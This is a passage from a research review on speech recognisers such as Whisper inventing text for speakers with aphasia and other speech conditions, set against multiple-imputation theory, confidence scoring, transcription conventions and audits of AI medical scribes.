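This seems to conflict with Barański and colleagues, who found invented text in 17.1% of clips with added silence. But Mei and colleagues added silence only at the beginning, which usually left about twenty seconds of the first window for speech, and Barański and colleagues report that an added sound's position matters as well as its length. Mei and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about long pauses in the middle or at the end of a recording, where a speaker with aphasia might be searching for a word.

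Recordings of speakers with aphasia produced 85 of the inventions and recordings of the other speakers produced 65, but the groups did not differ significantly on any single edit. If each group supplied half the recordings and every invention were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

After the early cut, Whisper tended to add one or two words that seemed to continue the sentence. This is closer to ordinary imputation than inventing a recipe during silence is, because the speaker had kept talking after the cut. Researchers could use the uncut recordings to check how often these guesses are right.

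### Later versions and other services

Whisper improved during 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in which it had invented text, in December, only 12 still produced inventions, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Some of the improvement was likely due to chance, because they had chosen the clips for failing, but 125 had failed twice, so most of the improvement must be real. They attribute it to an update in late November. In a random sample of 250 clips from the full set, they found one new invention.

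They also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This test favoured the other services, because the clips that make Whisper invent text may not be the ones that make another recogniser do so. Mei and colleagues' wider comparison partly answers this objection, although they only spot-checked the other services for inventions. Ginjala and colleagues later found that Granite-Speech 8B added about as many words as Whisper large-v3 when they erased parts of the audio, so the problem is no longer confined to OpenAI and may never have been.

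Neither aphasia study tested a system newer than early 2024. More recent evidence comes from people with other speech conditions.

### Stuttering, dementia and dysarthria

The closest comparison is a study of stuttering, *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025), which used the same two-run method on more than 2,600 podcast clips. Every clip lasted three seconds, so Whisper always received the same amount of padding, and differences in length cannot explain the results.

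| Type of speech | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Any stuttering | 14% | 2.9% |
| Drawn-out sounds | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The newer model invented far less text, but it still did so about three times as often on stuttered clips as on fluent ones. Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-j-just", were the worst trigger for both models. These repetitions fill the recording with sound, so silence can't be the only cause. When one speaker repeated the first sound of "lot", large-v3 wrote "blah blah blah blah". Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, regard such output as degrading and treat it as a separate kind of harm.

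There are observations of Whisper inventing text for speakers with dementia, but no rates. Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025), in *WhisperD*, report that Whisper wrote nothing when people spoke very quietly and invented text when it failed to recognise what they said. After they trained it further on recordings of people with dementia, the model made fewer errors, but it also used context to guess words that human transcribers had found unintelligible. These guesses counted as errors, although nobody knows whether they were wrong.

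*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) gives ten examples from the 50 worst transcripts in its test of recognisers on Dutch speech. Five of the ten had no clear link to the speaker's words in sound or meaning.

Dysarthria affects control of the muscles used for speaking, so words may be slurred even when the speaker has no trouble finding them. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 utterances from eight speakers. For the four speakers with severe dysarthria, every service had a word error rate above 51%.

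OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 60.1% for these speakers, partly because it drifted into other languages, the same fault that accounted for most of Mei and colleagues' confirmed inventions. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech verbatim reduced the rate to 52.9%. Adding a sentence telling it not to guess made little difference. Only the two Deepgram services returned empty transcripts, 14 in all. Alsayegh and Masood capped the error rate for each utterance at 100%, so a long invention counted no more than a transcript with every word wrong.

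Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, gave ten newer models a description of the speaker's condition. The description did not help the models recognise the words, and in the two models checked, the wrong diagnosis worked as well as the right one. Voxtral-Small, which is built on a language model, inserted more words when given the description. Training it on dysarthric speech instead cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. Moure and colleagues conclude that the models' training data had lacked similar speech.

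### What remains after adjusting for pauses

If the aphasia effect is real, the two groups' recordings must differ in some way that the regressions don't fully measure. Neither regression includes mispronounced words, false starts or the length of the longest pause. The stuttering results make false starts a plausible explanation, and the high odds for Wernicke's aphasia suggest mispronounced words.

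Some of the remaining effect may come from pauses. A voice activity detector makes mistakes, and the non-vocal share is only a rough measure of the pauses that matter. A regression that uses a rough measure of a cause adjusts for only part of its effect. The rest tends to be attributed to related factors, and aphasia is closely related to pausing.

This leftover effect isn't in itself evidence of MNAR, even though it seems to depend on something hidden, because a feature that researchers left out of a regression may still be in the recording. For example, the regression has no variable for slurring, but Whisper still receives the sound of a slurred word. Both regressions also predict whether Whisper added words, not whether the recording lost any.

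To show that words are missing not at random (MNAR), researchers would need evidence that the chance of losing a word depends on which word it was, even among recordings that otherwise sound the same. This may well happen in aphasia if some words are harder to produce than others. Researchers could test this for words that a speaker attempted, because AphasiaBank's transcribers often note the intended word beside a speech error. For words that a speaker didn't say at all, they would need a task with a known answer, such as naming a picture.

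## How much confidence a filled gap deserves

A constructed value deserves less confidence than a recorded one, and Rubin's rules for multiple imputation calculate how much less.

### Rubin's combining rules

Suppose an analyst fills the gaps in a dataset $m$ times with fresh random draws. Each completed dataset $l$ gives an estimate $\hat Q_l$, such as the share of people who say "yes", and a variance $U_l$, the square of the estimate's standard error. *Bootstrap inference for multiple imputation under uncongeniality and misspecification* sets out the quantities that the analyst then needs:

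$$\bar Q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\hat Q_l \qquad U=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}U_l \qquad B=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l=1}^{m}(\hat Q_l-\bar Q)^2$$

$$T=U+\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$\bar Q$ is the pooled estimate. The within-imputation variance $U$ is the uncertainty that would remain with no gaps, because a survey reaches only a sample of people. The between-imputation variance $B$ measures how much the result varies from one set of fills to another. The total variance $T$ is the sum of $U$, $B$ and a smaller term, $B/m$, which is included because an average of only $m$ fills depends partly on chance.

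In the survey of 1,000 spoken answers, noise hid 200 soft voices and left 560 yeses and 240 noes audible. Treat the 1,000 people as a random sample from a large population in which 60% would say "yes". The analyst wrongly assumes that the hidden answers resemble the audible ones and fills the gaps five times. The draws might come out like this:

| Fill | "Yes" answers put into the 200 gaps | "Yes" among all 1,000 |
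|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 136 | 69.6% |
| 3 | 141 | 70.1% |
| 4 | 144 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 149 | 70.9% |

The pooled estimate is 70.0%. $U$ is $0.7\times0.3/1000$, or 0.00021, and $B$ is about 0.00005. $T$ is about 0.00027, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 67% to 73%. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* uses a t distribution to allow for the small number of fills, but here this widens the interval by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

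An analyst who filled the gaps once and then treated them as real data would report $U$ alone and get a margin of 2.8 points instead of 3.2. Dumelle and colleagues point out that a single fill tends to make standard errors too small, whatever the method. The error is mild here because only a fifth of the answers are missing. If noise had hidden half of them, the margin should be about 4.0 points, but the single fill would still give 2.8.

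### Proper imputation

The random draws have to include every source of uncertainty. The analyst fills the gaps with "yes" 70% of the time, but it is easy to overlook that this 70% is itself an estimate from 800 audible answers. An imputation that allows for the uncertainty in that estimate is called proper. The analyst would first draw a plausible value for the share of "yes" answers, perhaps 68% or 71%, use it to fill the 200 gaps, and then draw a new share for the next fill.

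With very many fills, the arithmetic shows the difference:

| How the analyst fills the gaps | Variance reported | Number of audible answers that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Once, treating the result as real | 0.000210 | 1,000 |
| Many times, always at 70% | 0.000252 | 833 |
| Many times, with a new share for each fill | 0.000263 | 800 |

The analyst heard from 800 people, so only the last row is correct. Multiple imputation has rightly added no information about the other 200.

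Analysts usually get proper imputations by drawing from a Bayesian model in which the parameters are uncertain. Nielsen showed that these draws are not always proper, and argued that they can be inefficient even when they are proper.

### The right width around the wrong value

The interval from 67% to 73% misses the true 60%, even though the imputation was proper. More fills would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, raises this objection to multiple imputation in general, arguing that the draws approximate whatever distribution the analyst assumed and that repeating them does not show the assumption is right.

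With the faulty memory card, which wipes answers at random, the same procedure gives an interval of roughly 57% to 63%. Nothing in the calculation shows that this interval is right and the other one wrong.

Manski prefers to start with what can be concluded from the data without any assumption about the gaps. If all 200 hidden answers were "no", the share of yeses among the 1,000 people would be 56%, and if all were "yes" it would be 76%. That range is wide, but it contains the true share no matter why the answers are missing. In real surveys the range can be wider. In 2001, 43.6% of the families in a large US survey had missing income data, so the family poverty rate could have been anywhere from 11.0% to 31.5%. The Census Bureau got 14.6% by imputing incomes copied from similar households, much as the analyst copied Ana's income for Dev. Manski quotes the bureau's admission, about a housing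 survey, that it doesn't know how close its imputed values are to the actual ones.

This approach needs a list of possible values. The list is short for a yes-or-no answer or for the sounds that could complete a word partly hidden by a cough. For two seconds of unexplained silence, it would have to include the empty transcript and every sentence that fits in that time, so the bounds would rule out almost nothing.

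### Ten answers from a language model

Van Buuren, a statistician who has written a textbook on imputation, took from this theory the requirement that a language model's output should be more uncertain when more information is missing. The experiment with gpt-4o-mini collected ten answers to each of 400 questions from SQuAD, a collection in which each answer is a phrase in the accompanying passage. It also varied how much of the passage the model received: all of it, the first 50%, 30% or 10%, or none.

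Van Buuren measured the spread of the ten answers in two ways. If $p_k$ is the share of runs that give answer $k$, then

$$\text{agreement}=\max_k p_k \qquad\qquad \text{response entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

One question is what the theme of Super Bowl 50 was, and the correct answer is its golden anniversary. Van Buuren lists five answers the model gave without the passage. "Celebration of Champions" appears twice and three others once each, so agreement is 0.4 and entropy is 1.33. If all five answers matched, agreement would be 1 and entropy would be 0.

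Entropy was the better predictor of accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy between questions each measure explained (R²), for all 400 questions and for 148 "context-sensitive" questions, whose answers depended heavily on the passage.

| Passage kept | All questions: agreement | All questions: entropy | Context-sensitive: agreement | Context-sensitive: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
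| 10% | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| 50% | 0.186 | 0.243 | 0.307 | 0.355 |

The advantage is consistent but small, and entropy still leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained in the full sample.

The most striking result is for the context-sensitive questions, where accuracy fell to 0.05 as van Buuren removed the passage, but agreement fell only to 0.52. Anyone who took agreement as the chance of a right answer would have overestimated that chance tenfold. However, van Buuren chose these questions partly by their entropy, which had to be at least 0.5 without the passage. With ten answers, that rules out every question on which nine or ten agreed, so the subset excludes the cases in which entropy would fail. The other criteria required all ten answers to be right with the full passage and at most four to be right without it, which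 guaranteed a large drop in accuracy. Van Buuren acknowledges the problem with entropy and points to the full sample, where the pattern is similar but weaker.

### When all ten answers agree

The earlier figures for this experiment correspond to three of van Buuren's categories. A fourth contains the remaining questions, which by elimination are those the model didn't always answer correctly even with the passage.

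| Category | Questions | Answers without the passage | Entropy without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 54 (13.5%) | The same right answer every time | 0 |
| Biased | 41 (10.2%) | The same wrong answer every time | 0 |
| Uncertain | 175 (43.8%) | Varied | Above 0 |
| Other | 130 (32.5%) | Mixed | Mixed |

The model's answer to which team represented the AFC in Super Bowl 50 was memorised, and its answer to what "AFC" means was biased. Agreement is 1 and entropy is 0 in both categories, so neither measure can tell them apart. The model was wrong on 41 of the 95 questions in the two categories. So among the questions it could reliably answer with the passage, a unanimous answer without the passage was wrong 43% of the time.

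Repeated answers also fall short of proper imputation because every run uses the same trained model with the same internal settings, like filling the 200 survey gaps at 70% every time. The runs therefore can't show how far the model itself might be wrong. Van Buuren treats entropy as the counterpart of $B$ and suggests that token probabilities could serve as that of $U$. The experiment didn't use token probabilities, so it has no counterpart of $T$.

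Van Buuren also tested only one type of gap, always cutting the passage from the end. He says it remains an open question how entropy responds to other patterns of missing text.

### Is softmax to blame?

Van Buuren suggests that the overconfidence may come from softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, because it concentrates probability on the most common answer even when the input is uninformative. As an alternative, van Buuren proposes predictive mean matching, which fills a gap by copying the value of a randomly chosen "donor" with similar characteristics. Asked for a stranger's eye colour, such a system would draw from the colours in the whole population. Given the stranger's hair colour as well, it would draw from a narrower group.

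But softmax can produce the same draws. Suppose 50% of people have brown eyes, 30% blue and 20% green. If the model's raw scores are $\ln 0.5$, $\ln 0.3$ and $\ln 0.2$, softmax at temperature 1 gives

$$p_{\text{brown}}=\frac{e^{\ln 0.5}}{e^{\ln 0.5}+e^{\ln 0.3}+e^{\ln 0.2}}=0.5$$

and likewise 0.3 and 0.2 for the others. Any overconfidence must then come from the scores, which the model learns in training, or from the temperature. Van Buuren ran the model at 0.7, which in this example would raise brown to 57% and cut green to 15%. Part of the missing spread may therefore be due to the experiment's own setting.

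Speech recognisers give further reason to doubt that softmax causes overconfidence. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that Whisper's softmax probabilities were reasonably accurate for clean and moderately noisy speech. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Beam search sometimes keeps a token that ranked second at its step because it leads to a better sentence. Softmax can't give a second-ranked token a probability above 50%, so it is underconfident when that token is right.

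Softmax doesn't erase the signs of doubt in question answering either. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three language models on factual questions without supporting passages. It rated each way of measuring confidence by the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score taken from the first token of a single answer averaged 0.820. Agreement between several sampled answers reached 0.793 even when they were compared by meaning instead of exact wording, and asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.700.

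Van Buuren presents the softmax explanation as plausible but didn't test it. Researchers could test it by comparing the same model's answers at several temperatures, or by training a model on questions with missing passages and checking whether its softmax probabilities spread out.

### Running a recording again

The two-run check that Koenecke and colleagues used works only if the transcription involves some randomness. If every run stays at temperature 0, the transcripts should all match, so the entropy across them is zero whether the words are right or wrong.

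Even when the output depends partly on chance, a stock phrase can appear in every run. Suppose each run on a particular hum has a 99% chance of producing "thank you". Ten runs will then all agree about 90% of the time. If instead no sentence has more than a 5% chance, two runs will match at most 5% of the time. Rerunning therefore exposes an improvised recipe far more reliably than a sign-off like this. Manski's objection applies here too, because further runs only give a better estimate of what the model tends to write.

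Comparing several recognisers should help identify invented text, but less so when they invent the same phrases. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) found considerable overlap between the inventions of seven recognisers: four versions of Whisper and three models from NVIDIA. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked the invented text in each model's output. On average, a model's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total. All seven models had thirteen inventions in common, including "thank you", "okay" and "you know".

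This overlap doesn't show that the models invent the same words on the same clip, which would make comparing their transcripts ineffective. The study is poorly suited to measuring how often that happens, because it used clips on which the models disagreed. If all seven had written "thank you" over the same cough, their transcripts would have matched and the clip would probably have been left out. The overlap is still a reason not to treat the seven transcripts as independent evidence.

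Silence causes a different problem. A varied set of guesses is what multiple imputation should produce when a value is missing, but over room tone every guess is wrong. Entropy mixes two kinds of doubt, which a standard identity separates:

$$H=H(\text{words or none})+P(\text{words})\times H(\text{which words})$$

The first term is the doubt about whether anybody spoke, and the second is the doubt about what they said. Here are four hypothetical sets of ten runs over room tone:

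| Output of the ten runs | Total entropy | Doubt about whether anybody spoke | Doubt about which words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different sentences | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Five empty, five different sentences | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| "Thank you" ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten empty transcripts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same entropy, although one is completely wrong and the other completely right. In the first row, the high entropy is a good reason to distrust each sentence, but all ten runs wrongly imply that somebody spoke. The second row has lower entropy and is closer to the truth. For transcripts, it would be more useful to report the share of empty runs separately from how much the wording varies among the rest.

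### Do confidence scores fall when nobody speaks?

A recogniser also produces probabilities in a single run, but Whisper's often don't drop far enough on non-speech audio to identify it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* applied Whisper's default rule for silence, which combines the no-speech probability with the average log-probability, to 26,963 test clips of everyday sounds and background noise. The rule classified 72.6% of the clips as speech with the small model and 86.9% with large-v3.

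These figures and the paper's rates for particular collections of sounds are based on scores, not on a check of what Whisper wrote. The paper also doesn't report how many clips passed because of each score. Stray voices in the recordings are unlikely to explain the result, because in one collection large-v3's rate fell only from 75.0% to 73.6% when the researchers removed clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds.

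Heavy noise over real speech also makes the scores less reliable. Huo and colleagues mixed sentences with noise that had the rhythm and pitch range of speech but no words. The accuracy of Whisper's confidence barely changed until the noise had roughly three to ten times the energy of the voice. Beyond that point, 10% to 20% of tokens were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7. The researchers had already removed obvious inventions, partly using low log-probabilities and high no-speech probabilities, so these figures mostly describe confident mishearings.

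Huo and colleagues then trained a small program to find overconfident tokens and lower their scores. In the noisiest recordings, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. But the new scores were barely better at separating right tokens from wrong ones, with the error rate falling only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

A low average error in confidence scores can hide large errors on invented text, because inventions are rare. Jia and Van hamme grouped tokens by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy on clean audiobook speech. The softmax scores of their own recogniser were off by 1.75 percentage points on average but by 20.04 points in the worst group. Adding a small module that uses the scores and ranks of each token and its neighbours reduced these errors to 0.30 and 4.50 points. Jia and Van hamme also tested the module on noisy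 and conversational speech, but not on recordings without speech.

A confidence module can't score a word that the recogniser left out, because there is no token to score. An empty transcript has the same problem. Most word-level confidence scores therefore don't help decide whether a blank means silence or lost speech.

Averaging along the transcript causes trouble too. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) makes this point about language models: a short doubtful phrase disappears among many confident words. Whisper's average log-probability has the same weakness. Suppose a window contains 20 tokens of clear speech, each with a log-probability of −0.1, followed by a five-token invention at −2.5 each:

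$$\frac{20\times(-0.1)+5\times(-2.5)}{25}=-0.58$$

The window as a whole easily passes the limit of −1, although the invented text would fail on its own. In *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026) look instead for a sudden drop in confidence between neighbouring tokens. In the earlier example of "Thanks for watching", only the first word had low confidence. But a phrase that Whisper writes with high confidence from the first word would show no drop.

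Confidence scores from recognisers built on language models are a useful but imperfect guide to invented text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested whether the spread of token probabilities, measured as entropy, could identify inventions by two such models. On recordings from the European Parliament, average entropy flagged half of Qwen-2-Audio's inventions, and half of the flags were false. On telephone calls, it flagged 83% of the inventions, and 55% of the flags were false.

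Waldendorf and colleagues conclude that these measures work better on noisy conversation because the models are more uncertain there. That may be true, but their main score, which combines the share of inventions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, also rises automatically when inventions are more common. Qwen-2-Audio invented text in about 20% of the calls and about 3% of the parliamentary recordings. The labels are also approximate, because they come from an automatic comparison with the correct transcript and may count badly garbled speech as invention.

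Low confidence can also reflect how a person speaks. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) calculated the average confidence of CTC recognisers for 3,229 speakers in 12 languages, many with speech disorders. Confidence was lower for people who spoke slowly (a correlation of 0.50 with speech rate) or paused often (−0.35 with pause rate). The paper doesn't compare confidence with invented text, but a service that flagged every transcript below a fixed confidence would probably flag slow speakers more often, whether or not their transcripts contained any.

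All these scores measure how likely the words are given the audio and the text so far, but a phrase can be likely regardless of the audio. *Residual Stream Contrast* tests for this by feeding Whisper's decoder the finished transcript twice, once with the real recording and once with blank audio, and measuring how much the decoder's internal values change. If they hardly change, the words probably didn't depend on the sound. On 1,663 examples, this separated inventions from genuine transcripts better than the average log-probability did. With the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine transcripts, it caught 19 more of every 100 inventions.

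## Reporting what was filled in

A confidence score is of little use unless readers see it. Statistical agencies have marks for values they had to guess, as human transcribers do for words. Some statisticians and economists, however, doubt that analysts should fill the gaps at all.

### Manski's case against routine imputation

Manski's paper on imputed data (*Journal of Labor Economics*, 2025) is subtitled "The Allure of Making Stuff Up". The allure is that a researcher with a filled-in dataset can run the usual analysis as though nobody had skipped a question.

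The argument starts with an identity. In the survey of 1,000 spoken answers, let $y$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is audible and 0 if noise hid it. The share of people who said "yes" is then

$$E(y)=E(y\mid z=1)\,P(z=1)+E(y\mid z=0)\,P(z=0)$$

Of the answers, 80% were audible, and 70% of those were "yes", so

$$E(y)=0.70\times0.80+E(y\mid z=0)\times0.20$$

The recordings supply every number except $E(y\mid z=0)$, the share of "yes" among the hidden answers. An analyst who imputes has to fill in a value for it, and the estimate is right in a large sample only if that value is right. Every method of filling the gaps therefore makes an assumption about the hidden answers, even if the analyst never states it.

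The usual assumption is that hidden answers resemble audible ones, at least among similar people:

$$P(y\mid z=0)=P(y\mid z=1)$$

Manski calls this assumption untestable because checking it would require the hidden answers. More draws don't help, because one completed dataset converges to the same value as a hundred. Even if the assumption is correct, draws are unnecessary for this question, because the analyst can add 70% of 200 to the 560 audible yeses. That result is more precise because it contains no random noise.

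Without any assumption, $E(y\mid z=0)$ could be anything from 0 to 1:

$$0.56\le E(y)\le 0.56+0.20=0.76$$

This is the 56% to 76% range given earlier, which contains the true 60%. Its width equals the share of answers that are missing, so only reducing that share or making a believable assumption would narrow it, and interviewing more people wouldn't.

In 2011, 38.4% of the 86,038 families in the Census Bureau's survey had missing income data. The US family poverty rate could therefore have been anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%, a range still about 20 points wide. The Bureau imputed the missing data and estimated the rate at 17.6%.

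The width of that range means that, for 20% of families, the data didn't show whether they were poor. This is less than 38.4%, probably because many families with one missing figure had reported enough other income to show that they weren't poor. The official estimate in effect counts 18.5% of the undetermined 20% as poor, against 17.4% of the rest. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey can't confirm it.

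If a decision requires a single number, Manski suggests the midpoint of the range, which minimises the largest possible error. For the spoken answers the midpoint is 66%, which is closer to the truth than the imputed 70%. For poverty it is 23.9%, which counts half of the doubtful families as poor, nearly three times the rate among the others. The midpoint doesn't use anything economists know about incomes.

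### Why agencies fill gaps anyway

Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, defends the method for public databases that one organisation builds and other people analyse, most of them with software that accepts only complete data. A census bureau can fill the gaps once, and thousands of users can then study poverty by region, age or schooling. If the bureau left the gaps unfilled, each user would have to derive a new range for every question. Manski's formulas for these ranges become much more complicated when the missing values are explanatory factors, such as a parent's schooling, instead of outcomes.

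Rubin accepted that whoever builds the database has to model the missing values correctly. He and Manski disagree about whether anyone can, and Manski finds no evidence in Rubin's article that database builders do.

The best evidence for Rubin's side comes from surveys with rich observed data, such as the Slovenian poll, where the estimates assuming MAR came within a percentage point of the referendum result. The assumption becomes easier to believe as the recorded answers better predict the missing ones.

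Defenders can also vary the assumption and report what changes, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. For the spoken answers it might look like this:

| Assumed share of "yes" among the 200 hidden answers | Share of "yes" among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 76% |
| 70%, as among the audible answers | 70% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% (the truth in this example) | 60% |
| 0% | 56% |

The table shows which conclusions depend on the choice of row, though not which row is true. In every row, most people said "yes". The claim that at least two thirds did holds only if at least 107 of the 200 hidden answers were "yes", and a reader can judge whether that is likely.

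This is a good answer to Manski in principle, but analysts often don't provide the information it needs. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) quote a review in which very few papers fully described their imputation method and its assumptions.

The reader of a transcript is in much the same position as the user of Rubin's database, with only the finished text to work from. Bounds help little because too many sentences could fill a gap, but flagging the doubtful words is a practical remedy.

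### One letter beside each number

Statistical agencies exchange data using standards from SDMX, an international initiative. The standards include a list of one-letter codes for the status of a figure, which SDMX revised to clarify the difference between an estimated value and one that a receiving agency has imputed. The European environmental network Eionet uses similar codes and separates data that nobody collected from data that cannot exist. These distinctions apply fairly well to speech.

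| Code | Meaning in statistics | Nearest equivalent in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| E | Estimated value | A word the recogniser guessed under a cough |
| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | A word that later software added to the transcript |
| L | Missing; nobody collected the data | Speech lost when the line dropped |
| M | Missing; the data cannot exist | A stretch in which nobody spoke |

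SDMX's example for M is a level of schooling that a country's education system doesn't have.

A tool from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) accepts a blank only if a status column explains it, according to the ONS's *Handling missing observed values*. HL7, which sets standards for health records, also asks for a reason when a cancelled observation has no value.

Flags make the data usable by both sides of the dispute over imputation. Users who trust the agency can ignore them, while those who side with Manski need them to identify and delete the imputed values before calculating the range.

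### How transcribers mark what they cannot hear

AphasiaBank is part of a larger archive, TalkBank, whose transcribers use the CHAT format. TalkBank's *Tools for Analyzing Talk* explains most of the marks below, and TalkBank's *CHAT Transcription Symbol Summary* gives the shorter list for AphasiaBank. The last mark comes from another list, *CHAT Transcription Symbols*.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
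|---|---|---|
| xxx | Speech the transcriber cannot make out | I want xxx |
| www | Speech the transcriber left out, with a reason on a separate line | www (talks to spouse) |
| | The unspoken part of a word whose meaning is clear | sit(ting) |
| [: ] | The intended word, beside the one the speaker said | tried [: cried] |
| 0 | A whole word the speaker omitted | I want 0to go |
| [?] | The transcriber's best guess | |

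The marks keep what the speaker said apart from what the transcriber supplied. If a speaker with aphasia says "tried" for "cried", a therapist can see both the error and the likely target. TalkBank warns that omitted words are difficult to code reliably and that their identity is often a guess, but the zero at least tells the reader that nobody said the word. (Since 2024 the code has had an extra prefix, so that grammar software doesn't analyse the missing word as a real one.)

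Analysis software can use the marks too. TalkBank's programs leave out xxx when they calculate the average length of an utterance. Mei and colleagues used the marks to keep unintelligible words out of their comparison of six speech services, so no service lost points for a word the human transcribers hadn't understood either.

SALT Software, a program for analysing speech samples, similarly uses X for one unintelligible word, XX for a longer stretch and XXX for a whole utterance. The University of Texas's *Unintelligible Words and neologisms(xxx)* tells transcribers to write xxx when in doubt rather than guess the target word. According to the same guidance, this becomes harder as transcribers get to know the material. Someone who has heard forty versions of Cinderella will probably hear "slipper" in a mumble, so human transcribers need a rule to keep their own expectations out of the text.

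### Describing the gap to another model

A note that a value is missing may be more useful to a language model than an estimate of that value. Hayat and Hasan (2024), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Enhancing Data Imputation with Pre-trained Language Models*, turned each row of a table into sentences, such as "The alcohol content in the wine is 12.47." They used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a phrase for each kind of gap, such as "Malic acid quantity missing for this wine sample", and then trained two smaller language models on these sentences to classify the samples.

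The descriptions led to better classifications than any of six methods that fill in numbers, including MICE, missForest and the column average, under MCAR, MAR and MNAR. The table gives the percentage of samples that each model classified correctly under MNAR on the three hardest datasets.

| Dataset | Llama 2, best numerical method | Llama 2, gap described | FLAN-T5, best numerical method | FLAN-T5, gap described |
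|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 44.8 | 54.8 | 39.2 | 52.8 |
| Seeds | 76.4 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Wine | 75.6 | 85.6 | 74.2 | 82.4 |

Much of this gain may come from how the gaps were created. In the MNAR tests, the values removed were the lowest 30% in a column, so a model that reads "malic acid quantity missing" can learn that the wine had little malic acid. An estimate near the average hides this clue. The advantage would shrink or reverse if new data went missing for a different reason.

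None of the rival methods kept a flag beside its estimate, so the experiment can't show whether a flagged estimate would have done as well. The datasets are also small. The wine data contain 178 samples, and each test used about 36 of them. Ten percentage points therefore amount to three or four wines per run.

In a further test under MCAR, the specific descriptions worked better than general labels such as "NaN" or "Missing value". This is better evidence that the wording itself helps, because under MCAR a gap carries no information about the hidden value. For speech, the result suggests giving the next program a note such as "the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible" instead of a blank or an invented answer. Hayat and Hasan tested only tables and classification, so it is unclear whether this would improve a summary of a conversation.

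### Medical notes and the missing recording

An AI scribe is a program that drafts the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. It usually combines a speech recogniser with a language model that summarises the transcript, and either can introduce invented text.

In October 2024 the Associated Press published an investigation of Whisper's use in medicine, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). The article reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla, which estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was addressing the problem. Schellmann is also one of the five researchers behind both aphasia studies.

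Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons". As a result, neither the reporters nor a hospital that later wanted to check could establish how often the notes contained invented text. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but without the recording they had to rely on memory.

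Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf readers of automatic captions also have no way to identify invented words hidden in the surrounding text.

Deleting the audio protects patients, because a stolen recording of a consultation could do serious harm. But it also prevents anyone from later checking the note against what was said. Two audits from 2026 avoided this problem by using simulated or research recordings that had been kept.

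According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Canadian province's purchasing agency gave scribe vendors two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators checked the resulting notes. Of the 20 products the agency later approved, nine had fabricated information. Some notes recorded blood tests or referrals that nobody had mentioned, or stated that there were "no masses found". Twelve products named a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

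Accuracy counted for 4% of the purchasing score and the vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%. A product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. The vendors generated the notes without anyone watching, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers these inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are careful and people review the notes. At the time of the audit, however, Ontario's scribes did not have to include a feature for doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes.

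A larger audit supports the case for marking gaps. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 tried to refute the more important ones. After this check, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that the panel had not refuted.

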